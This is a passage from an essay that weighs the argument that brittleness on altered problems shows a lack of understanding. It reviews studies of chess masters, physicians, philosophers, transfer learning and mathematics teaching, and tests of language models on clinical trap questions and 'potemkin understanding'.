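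The likely reason is that masters know a great many small groups of pieces, or chunks, and a random board contains a few of them by chance. In a second paper, *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) support an estimate of about 50,000 chunks per master. They also report that players remember mirror-image positions less well, even though swapping left and right leaves every attack and defence unchanged (only castling differs).

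Choosing a move tests a chess player's understanding more directly than recalling a random board, which has little in it to understand. In a 2008 experiment by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, strong players looked for the quickest win in a position that had both a famous five-move win and a less familiar three-move win. Many found the famous win and missed the shorter one. Players were much better at finding the shorter win when a small change to the position ruled out the famous one.

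The familiar win lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, or 600 points on the Elo chess rating scale. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% against them (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(600/400))). The familiar win affected stronger players less. In a related study, players who had found the familiar win said they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the win they already had.

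This is brittleness as defined here, because adding a slower way to win doesn't make the fast one harder to play. It is mild, though, since the players still won. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested players on positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it. This test is closer to the shortened locker puzzle, where the familiar answer is wrong, and its result supports the critics. People who understood chess gave up the habit when it would have lost them the game, whereas many people who had just practised Luchins's water-jar method kept using it when it no longer worked.

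Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players play a computer version of the game in which either the cards had new names or the player of the lowest card led the next round instead of the winner. The new names did little lasting harm. Changing who led hurt experts more than novices at first, though the experts recovered with practice.

This result doesn't prove that expertise makes the mind rigid, though people sometimes cite it as proof, because the second change affected how good players plan. They plan several rounds ahead, and those plans depend on who will lead. A novice who has no plan loses nothing when the rule changes. The experts' larger drop also doesn't mean that they ended up playing worse than the novices. The study is better evidence about how quickly experts relearn than about whether they understood bridge.

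### Doctors, philosophers and physics teachers

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, among others, to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gives a better chance of surviving five years but carries a risk of dying during treatment. Some physicians read how many patients out of 100 live, and others read how many die.

| | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
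|---|---|---|
| Surgery: during treatment | 90 live | 10 die |
| Surgery: after five years | 34 alive | 66 dead |
| Radiation: during treatment | 100 live | 0 die |
| Radiation: after five years | 22 alive | 78 dead |
| Physicians who chose surgery | 84% | 50% |

Every physician can subtract 90 from 100, yet if the two groups were alike, about a third of physicians or more would have chosen a different treatment after reading the other column. Their training did not protect them from this, even though the choice was closer to their daily work than the disease problem is to a student's.

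Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas, such as whether one may save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, or by pushing someone into its path. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though a large part of philosophers' work is comparing cases and looking for inconsistencies. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

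Even if the first case gave philosophers a reason to see the second differently, everyone had read both by the end, so a considered view of the pair shouldn't depend on the order. In a follow-up published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who said they specialised in these issues were no less affected than the rest. The experiments show that expert judgment changed with the order of the cases, which nearly all experts would call irrelevant, but they can't show that anyone was wrong, because philosophers disagree about the right answers.

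Dennis Proffitt, Mary Kaiser and David Whelan studied a question that does have a right answer. In a 1990 paper they asked people about wheels, including how they roll down a slope. If a wheel rolls without slipping, its acceleration is

a = g sin θ ÷ (1 + k)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the slope, and k depends on how far the wheel's mass lies from its centre. For a solid disc k is ½, and for a thin ring it is 1. Weight and size do not appear in the formula, so any solid disc beats any thin ring, which takes about 15% longer. High-school physics teachers misjudged wheels in much the same way as undergraduates did, and so did bicycle racers. Proffitt and colleagues think people struggle because they have to consider two things at once, the movement of the wheel as a whole and the distribution of its mass.

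The reply that the experts never understood the material is more plausible here. A teacher can understand falling stones and sliding blocks very well but have a weak grasp of rotation, which many school courses barely cover. That explanation doesn't work for the physicians, who needed no medical knowledge to see that the two columns match.

### Which experts adapt

In 1986 the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately but may not know why they work. Adaptive experts also understand the reasons, so they can change a procedure or invent a new one. Two cooks may make an equally good sauce from the same recipe, but when the kitchen runs out of eggs, only the one who knows that the eggs thicken it can choose a sensible substitute. Hatano and Inagaki thought that adaptive expertise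 develops when the work varies, when people can experiment without serious consequences, and when those around them value understanding more than speed.

The distinction between routine and adaptive experts gives defenders of the argument from brittleness a better premise, that adaptive experts cope with unfamiliar problems. It also explains why experience alone may not make someone flexible. But this premise would be true by definition too, unless researchers identified adaptive experts by something other than coping, such as their explanations. It is also hard to call specialists in moral philosophy routine experts, since they have no set procedure to follow.

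In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The expert's environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or forecast distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

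Differences in feedback account for much of the pattern above. Chess is perfectly regular and players see the consequences of a blunder within a few moves, and experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. They got far less feedback about slow wins, because a player who wins in five moves may never find out that three would have been enough. A physician never learns what they would have advised if a table had listed deaths, and a moral philosopher gets no relevant feedback. Expertise in one part of a profession therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in another, even when the expert clearly understands the subject.

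### Trap questions for physicians

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that each invite a habitual answer and contain a reason to reject it, and tested both physicians and language models on them. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners is less alert than usual, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a scan. But the patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more information. Another question concerns a doubtful blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1's answer was to repeat the reading on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

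Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. The researchers included a question only if a majority of three physicians judged that a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. The physicians who took the test presumably had the knowledge they needed, yet missed about a third of the questions.

Physicians missed 34% of the questions. Someone who guessed would miss about 80%, and someone who fell for every trap would miss them all. A single wrong answer is therefore only 2.4 times as likely from a guesser as from a physician (0.80 ÷ 0.34), and 2.9 times as likely from someone who falls for every trap (1 ÷ 0.34). A score over 100 questions is much more informative. DeepSeek-R1 scored well below the physicians, but closer to them than to a guesser.

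The physicians' errors may not all have come from habit. Their two-hour limit left 72 seconds per question, and three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist had to answer questions on eye disease and obstetrics. Nobody gave them ordinary versions of the same questions, so we can't tell from their 66% score how much the traps hurt their performance. The test wasn't neutral towards the models either, because the researchers designed the questions around habits they expected models to have.

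Newer models soon closed the gap. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, tested reasoning models on the same questions and compared them with the same five physicians. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok 4 did not differ significantly from the physicians, and GPT-5.1 rejected the forehead reading that had misled o1. But with only five physicians, the 95% confidence interval for the human average runs from 55% to 75%, so a wide range of scores would count as "on par with humans". Weaker models still do badly. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, report an average of 37% on this test across 61 models, many of them small.

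Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. Claude was reliably right on 55% of these and reliably wrong on 25%, which the researchers take as a sign that it is less prone to fixation than people. That conclusion is too strong, because choosing questions that physicians failed makes physicians look bad. A fair comparison would also show how physicians did on the questions that most models missed.

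Another test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), includes the ordinary versions that were missing, but only for models. It has 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair repeats most of the first but replaces the decisive clues, which changes the right diagnosis. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the first case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis for the second case 52% of the time. The figure was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

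Fixation may account for only part of these rates. The researchers chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable, and GPT-5 got only 54% of the first cases right. A model that favours one of two similar diseases will often get the first case right and the second wrong without fixating. Four physicians checked a sample of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but no physicians took the test in the paper's main comparison, so the human rate is unknown.

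To check the pairs, the researchers showed each altered case and its new diagnosis to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and kept the pair only if at least two of the three models rated the diagnosis correct. The same models then often missed that diagnosis when they had to produce it themselves. Like the students who could use the fortress story once someone mentioned it, the models seem to have recognised answers they did not produce on their own.

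### Problems that no expert had solved

All these tests altered something familiar. In November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with a given amount of flour and oven time. Each limit is a linear inequality, and together the limits enclose a many-sided shape whose points are the possible plans. If there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner of this shape.

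One problem was whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for linear programming. Such an algorithm would solve every linear program in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and grows no faster than some fixed power of them. Efficient methods had existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979, but the number of steps they took could also grow with the number of digits in the data. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the question in a list of problems for the twenty-first century. Experts had been solving special cases. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2023), for instance, found a strongly polynomial algorithm for programs in which each constraint involves at most two variables, or each variable appears in at most two constraints. OpenAI's system found one for all linear programs.

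The other problem began with the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of a shape. In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions are at most n − d edges apart. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that has two corners slightly farther apart than this limit. It remained open whether the greatest distance between two corners always stays below some fixed power of n and d. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still described this as "the central open problem in this area". The answer is no, and the proof has passed Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

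Experts had tried for years to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without success. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open group project on it in 2010, and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a question about families of overlapping sets. OpenAI's papers settled both problems.

Critics often treat novelty as a test that a machine can't pass without understanding, since it can't recall an answer that nobody has written down. This claim, that whoever copes with novelty must understand, reverses the first premise of the argument from brittleness. Anyone who holds it must now either accept that OpenAI's system understands some mathematics or give up the claim.

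Chess programs had already cast doubt on the idea that solving unfamiliar problems shows understanding. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and for decades programs have handled such positions better than grandmasters by searching through possible moves, yet many people deny that they understand chess. A sceptic could say that the new proofs also came from search, with a proof checker to discard the failures. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took, what the model had to do or how far researchers steered it. The more they steered it, the more of the credit they would deserve.

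However, something in the system must have picked out promising ideas, because blind search is not a plausible explanation. Even with only ten options at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs to try. Nor could a computer have found the counterexample by testing shapes one by one, because the smallest one in OpenAI's construction has, as Huiberts relays, about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. On an ability-based account of understanding, this selection of ideas is strong evidence that the system understands this domain. On Searle's view, neither this success nor the failures on altered puzzles are evidence about understanding.

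Solving an open problem is much stronger evidence of understanding than failing to solve one is evidence against it. Suppose a solver with understanding has a one in 1,000 chance of settling a given conjecture, and a solver without it has a one in a billion chance. Failure is then only about 1.001 times as likely without understanding, while success is a million times as likely with it. Selective publication matters less here than it did for easy questions, because even a million attempts would give the solver without understanding only about a 0.1% chance of success. But a published proof doesn't show how often the system fails on similar problems, so it is weak evidence of reliability.

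The Hirsch proof also doesn't show that the system would pass the altered puzzles, since an open conjecture has no familiar answer to mislead it. A chess master can find a three-move win when it is the only one but miss it when a famous win is also on the board. A machine could likewise prove an open conjecture and fail the altered puzzles. Testing this requires giving one system both kinds of problem, which outsiders can't yet do with the model behind the Hirsch proof because OpenAI has not named it.

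## Whether understanding predicts robustness in people

Chess masters and physicians sometimes fail on altered problems in their own fields, so understanding doesn't guarantee robustness. It may still make robustness more likely, and the "usually" version of the argument from brittleness depends only on this weaker claim. A test would compare people with equal practice and general ability to see whether those who understand a task better lose less performance when it changes.

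A person can score higher on altered problems without being more robust. Suppose Ana gets 95% of familiar problems right and 75% of altered ones, while Ben gets 75% and 55%. Ana scores higher on both, but each loses 20 percentage points, so she is no more robust than Ben. The people being compared also need to have had equal practice, because those who have practised more have usually met more variations. They need equal general ability because it could help them to understand the task and, separately, to adapt to a new version of it.

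### Measuring understanding without measuring transfer

Teachers often check whether a pupil understands a method by setting an unfamiliar problem, but a test of whether understanding predicts robustness would be circular if it measured understanding that way.

A better approach is to ask people why a method works, or have them judge other people's explanations, before they see the altered problems. This tests whether the ability to give or judge explanations predicts the ability to solve altered problems, both of which philosophers connect with understanding. Some people understand a method but explain it badly, and others recite an explanation they don't follow. These errors would usually make the link between understanding and robustness look weaker than it is.

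Asking people whether they understand is less reliable. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, then write step-by-step explanations of some of them. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If a study relied on such ratings, many people who said they understood a task would fail when it changed, even if real understanding protected people well.

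### Darts, digits and codes

In 1908, the psychologist Charles Judd described the classic experiment on this question, in which boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target looks higher than it is and the thrower has to aim below where it appears. Boys who had learned this theory and boys who had not did about equally well with the target 12 inches deep. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

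Judd didn't report any scores or even the number of boys. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried something similar with 90 older boys, using an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. A third received no explanation, a third read a short account of refraction, and the rest read the same account plus a sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further. The boys shot at a target 6 inches deep until they had hit it three times in a row, then did the same at 2 inches. A hit had to land within 0.7 inches of the centre, and a boy who kept the correction he had learned at 6 inches would have missed the centre by about 2 inches at the new depth.

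| Explanation | Shots needed at 6 inches | Shots needed at 2 inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that theory helps transfer, but their results fit the claim about robustness less well than Judd's do. The best-informed boys needed 1.4 fewer shots than the uninformed ones at both depths, so the theory seems to have helped them learn each task without giving extra protection against the change in depth. The difference at 6 inches could easily be due to chance, though the one at 2 inches probably isn't. Nobody checked whether the boys had understood the theory. Each boy read the explanation until he said he understood it, a kind of report that Rozenblit and Keil later found unreliable.

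George Katona compared learning by rule with learning by rote in *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940). He asked people to learn the digits 581215192226 and 293336404347. Together the digits form a series (5, 8, 12, 15, 19 and so on) that goes up by 3 and 4 in turn. People who looked for the rule and people who memorised the digits in groups of three did about equally well soon afterwards. Three weeks later, 23% of the first group could still reproduce the digits, but nobody in the second group could.

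That experiment tested memory, but Katona also used card tricks and geometric puzzles to study transfer. People who had memorised a solution did worse on new puzzles than people who had worked through examples that made the structure clear. Examples also worked better than a statement of the general principle, so Katona concluded that people can apply a principle without putting it into words. Measuring understanding only by what people write would therefore miss some of it.

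In 1958, G. M. Haslerud and Shirley Meyers tested whether students apply a rule better later if they have to work it out themselves. They gave 76 students 20 secret codes, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The students received the rule for half of the codes and had to work out the other half from an example. They solved about 8.6 of the ten codes with a rule and 5.3 of the ten without one. A week later, they had to recognise new sentences in the same codes, this time without any rules. They got 7.7 right for the codes whose rules they had been given and 8.0 for the codes they had to work out.

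Haslerud and Meyers saw this as strong evidence that people transfer a principle better if they have found it themselves. However, students who had never seen the codes got 54% right on the second test. If the first group remembered every code they had worked out and got 54% of the others right, they would have scored about 7.8, which would account for most of their improvement. The drop on the other ten codes is more interesting, because by the same reasoning the students should have scored about 9.4, but they scored 7.7. Many of them had evidently used a rule correctly without learning it well enough to recognise it a week later.

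### People who can say what they learned

The students in Gick and Holyoak's first study rarely thought of using the story about the general and the fortress to solve the tumour problem. In a sequel, *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories with the same solution and asked them to describe how the stories were alike. The quality of these descriptions was "highly predictive" of whether people later solved the tumour problem. Stating the general principle helped a lot when people had read two stories, but little when they had read only one.

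This avoids the circularity, because the researchers scored the descriptions separately from the tumour problem. But people tried the problem straight after the stories, in the same session. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested a larger change of setting in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*. In some experiments, people did an unrelated task after reading the stories and were given the tumour problem half an hour or a week later. The table gives the percentage who solved it. A "good" description mentioned at least one part of the shared solution, such as forces arriving from several directions.

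| When people met the problem | Good description, no hint | Poor description, no hint | Good description, after hint | Poor description, after hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the stories | 58 | 29 | 67 | 71 |
| After an unrelated task | 11 | 10 | 78 | 48 |
| After an unrelated task, with the problem reworded | 40 | 6 | 73 | 56 |

The groups were small, and the differences in the first row could be chance. The second row is more informative, and shows that after an unrelated task, people who had grasped what the stories shared were no more likely than the others to think of the solution without a hint, but were more likely to find it with one. In the last row, the tumour problem included the requirement that the rays arrive "all at once", which is also a feature of the stories. That cue seems to have helped mainly the people who had noticed the feature earlier. So understanding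 did predict robustness, but only when a hint or cue reminded people of what they had understood.

Teaching could supply much of that understanding. In their last experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak gave 23 students three examples and detailed questions about what the examples had in common. A week later, 74% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 7% and 23% in two similar groups that had compared two stories with less guidance.

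The closest match to the claim is *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2024), which taught a Sudoku technique to 271 American adults who had never played. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Participants had to find the digit that belonged in a marked cell because it couldn't go anywhere else in that row or column. Everyone worked through one example and 25 practice puzzles of the same type, then solved 64 test puzzles, most of which used different digits, a different cell or a column instead of a row.

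Only 88 people learned the technique reliably during practice. Most of the others narrowed the answer down to two digits and guessed, so they were right about half the time. For those who had learned it, new digits made no detectable difference, and switching between rows and columns slowed them by about 25% at first, with at most a small loss of accuracy.

After the test, Nam and McClelland asked people to explain their method. Of the 80 consistently successful solvers, 60 wrote explanations that both raters accepted as valid, and the other 20 wrote vague or incomplete ones.

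| Explanation | Practice puzzles right | Test puzzles right |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| Vague or incomplete | 91.8% | 92.1% |

People who could explain the method started behind those who couldn't and finished ahead of them, as the claim predicts. But they wrote their explanations after the test, so some of them may have worked the method out while solving the test puzzles. They may also just have been improving faster. Only 4 of the 64 test puzzles matched the practice puzzles in every respect, which is too few to show how much worse each person did when a puzzle changed. People who couldn't clearly explain the method still got 92% right, so whatever they had learned was robust too.

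### Concepts and procedures in mathematics

In all these comparisons, people who understood more may also have differed in other ways. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly choosing who receives a lesson about the underlying idea. Researchers who study mathematics teaching do this, and they separate conceptual knowledge, such as knowing why a method works, from procedural knowledge, the ability to carry it out.

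Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) studied children aged about nine to eleven who were learning to solve problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but many children write 12 or 15 because they take the equals sign as an instruction to add. Some children had a short lesson on what the equals sign means, and others were taught a procedure that gives the right answer. Most of the children who learned the concept worked out a correct procedure themselves and could use it on new kinds of problem. The children who learned the procedure used it on similar problems but transferred it less well to new ones. For example, a child who has only learned to add the 4 and the 5 would also answer 9 to 3 + 4 + 5 = 6 + __, where the answer is 6.

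This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because the lesson came first and the children who received it didn't choose it. But the lesson on procedure also improved children's grasp of the concept, so the experiment compared more understanding with less. A lesson about the equals sign may also help simply by making children read the whole problem.

Over longer periods, understanding and skill each improve the other. Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali (2001) found in *Developing conceptual understanding and procedural skill in mathematics* that children who knew more about decimals at the start gained more skill at placing them on a number line, and that children who gained more skill later gained more understanding. A single test can show that someone has both understanding and skill, but not which came first.

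### Passing the exam and missing the point

Physics teachers have known for decades that students can pass exams without this kind of understanding. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions about motion that require no calculation. In one, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, and students have to say which exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students who can recite the law choose the truck. When the physicist Eric Mazur gave the test at Harvard, one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or the student's own way of thinking.

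Solving more physics problems doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported in 2002 on 27 Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 problems, about 1,500 on average. Many still had common misconceptions, and the number of problems they had solved was only weakly related to how well they understood the concepts.

A more natural reading of these results is that the examinations didn't measure understanding, rather than that people who understand physics are brittle. On that reading, the students had skill without much understanding and failed when the questions changed, which is consistent with a link between understanding and robustness. Their failure is also a good precedent for critics of AI who distrust high scores on familiar problems. But researchers can't test the link with the inventory alone, because they would have to use the same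 answers to measure both understanding and robustness. They could instead use the inventory to measure understanding and altered examination problems to measure robustness.

Even real understanding doesn't make people fully robust. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with many years of science education to judge statements as quickly as they could. Some statements, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth", fit both science and a child's view of the world. Others, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun", fit only science. People were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subject areas tested, from fractions to germs. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill had similarly found that biology professors took longer to classify plants than animals as living things.

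Learning a scientific theory seems to suppress an earlier belief without erasing it. This suggests that understanding protects people less when they have to hurry. It doesn't contradict the claim that better understanding means smaller losses, since people who had never learned the science would presumably have done even worse.

Looking for an explanation can even impair learning. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder (2013) had people learn to sort examples into categories. Explaining why each example belonged to its category encouraged people to look for a broad pattern. When the pattern had exceptions, those who explained learned less well than those who didn't, because they held on to a rule that was only mostly right. Someone with an overgeneralised rule lacks understanding but may still give a fluent explanation, which is a problem for any study that measures understanding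 by asking for explanations.

### Robustness without understanding

If robustness often came from something other than understanding, it would be weak evidence of understanding, even in people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for successful behaviour by something that doesn't grasp why it succeeds. Termites build large, well-ventilated mounds, though no termite has a plan of one. Natural selection shaped this behaviour across many kinds of soil and weather, so it copes with ordinary variation without any termite needing to understand ventilation.

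Checklists may make people more reliable without improving their understanding. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world began using a 19-item surgical checklist, deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Surgeons already understood why a patient might need antibiotics before an operation, but they sometimes forgot to give them. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the hospitals may have improved in other ways, and a later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths. Still, a new member of staff can follow a checklist correctly on a chaotic day without knowing the reason for every item. The checklist stops helping in situations it wasn't designed for.

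A digger wasp is the usual example of competence that breaks down. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre repeated this about 40 times with one wasp. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, among others, used the story to illustrate mindless behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it.

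Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and found that most people who retold it left out Fabre's repeat of the experiment with wasps from another colony, which pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Probably neither colony understood burrows, and the second had more flexible habits. The retellings also show how easily people can repeat a striking failure and leave out successes by similar creatures, which is a risk with anecdotes about chatbots too.

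### Intelligence and schooling as common causes

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern general intelligence. It could produce a link between understanding and robustness even if neither affected the other. Suppose that intelligence has a correlation of 0.6 with understanding and 0.6 with robustness. Those two would then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with no direct connection between them. If researchers measured a correlation of 0.5, the part left after accounting for intelligence would be

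(0.5 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.22

which is less than half of what they started with. These numbers are invented, but few of the studies above measured intelligence, so some of their results may be inflated in this way.

Schooling could have the same effect. Nam and McClelland found that about 38% of people who had taken algebra or geometry in high school learned the Sudoku technique reliably during practice, compared with none of the 40 who had taken neither. Sudoku requires no algebra or geometry, but the courses may have taught people to follow a chain of deductions, or people already good at that may have been more likely to take them. Years of education alone accounted for about 3% of the variation in how many puzzles people solved, and adding the two courses raised this to about 17%. Nam and McClelland suspect that schooling and reasoning ability reinforce each other.

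Intelligence and schooling are unlikely to explain everything, though. They can't easily explain why randomly chosen lessons about a concept improved transfer, or why better-guided comparisons of stories helped students so much a week later.

The evidence supports a real but moderate link between understanding and robustness. The link is strongest when people know which idea is relevant and weakest when they have to think of it themselves or answer in a hurry. This is enough to support the "usually" version of the argument from brittleness, but it limits how much a single failure can show. In the Sudoku test, people who could explain a valid method failed on 4.8% of puzzles, while those who couldn't explain it clearly failed on 7.9%, only about 1.6 times as often. People who had never found a method and were guessing between two digits failed about 50% of the time, or about ten times as often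 as those who could explain one. A wrong answer was therefore fairly good evidence that someone had no working method, but poor evidence that someone with a working method didn't understand it.

A proper test of the claim would first measure people's intelligence and schooling, then randomly assign them to learn either a bare procedure or the reasons behind it. Everyone would practise until they were equally accurate on familiar problems. They would then explain the method, and raters who didn't know which lesson each person had received would score the explanations. After that, people would solve a mixture of familiar and altered problems, including some on which the practised answer was wrong. About 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between understanding and robustness, but each person would need to solve many problems of both kinds, because the difference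 between two scores is noisier than either score alone. Giving half of the people a hint that their earlier lesson was relevant would show whether those who failed had misunderstood the method or just hadn't thought of using it.

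## Whether machines fail in a different way

Defenders of the argument from brittleness can accept that people often fail on altered problems and reply that their argument is about which mistakes a system makes, not how many. Physics teachers know the mistake of putting the wrong distance into Newton's law of gravitation, and can usually tell from it what the student does understand. If machines make mistakes that no person would make, people can't interpret a machine's wrong answers in this way, and perhaps not its right answers either.

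### Right definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this reply into a formal argument. A short exam can show whether a person understands a concept, although it contains only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. The paper explains that this works because people misunderstand any given concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can detect all of them.

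An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let g be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in H and f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f = g

So a person who answers every question in S correctly must have the correct interpretation. But a machine may have an interpretation outside H, and then it can pass the same test and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They call each case the machine gets wrong a potemkin.

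Under the common rule, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose every person either knows this rule, believes the pattern is 5-8-5, or thinks any three-line poem counts. Suppose also that a machine checks only whether the middle line has seven syllables. The table shows who would call each poem a haiku.

| Syllables in each line | Person who knows the rule | Person who believes 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | Machine |
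|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4-7-6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only people who know the rule reject it. The machine also rejects it but then accepts the 4-7-6 poem, and this failure is a potemkin.

Whether a question is a keystone depends on the list of human interpretations. If one person judged haiku by the middle line alone, as the machine does, the 5-8-5 poem would no longer be a keystone. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people misunderstand haiku, let alone game theory.

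The definition also treats each person as applying one fixed rule to every case, which implies that anyone who passes the keystone never makes a mistake afterwards. But someone who knows the rule for haiku can still miscount the syllables in a line. This implication is even stricter than the first premise of the argument from brittleness.

### A test without people

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

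| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The models made the fewest errors on classification, although the published rates make it look like their weakest task. A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1. They did not rescale the other two rates.

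In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person doing this, but the researchers report no scores for people. They recruited experts to label examples and judge some of the answers, but relied on their own view that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways.

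People who can define a concept may not be able to apply it in some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. People also memorise definitions they can't apply. Some physics students can recite Newton's third law and still get the Force Concept Inventory's question about the truck and the car wrong. A machine that did the same would count as having potemkin understanding.

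Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications, but models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on further questions. If people who passed it showed a larger gain, that would be good evidence that machines misunderstand concepts differently from people.

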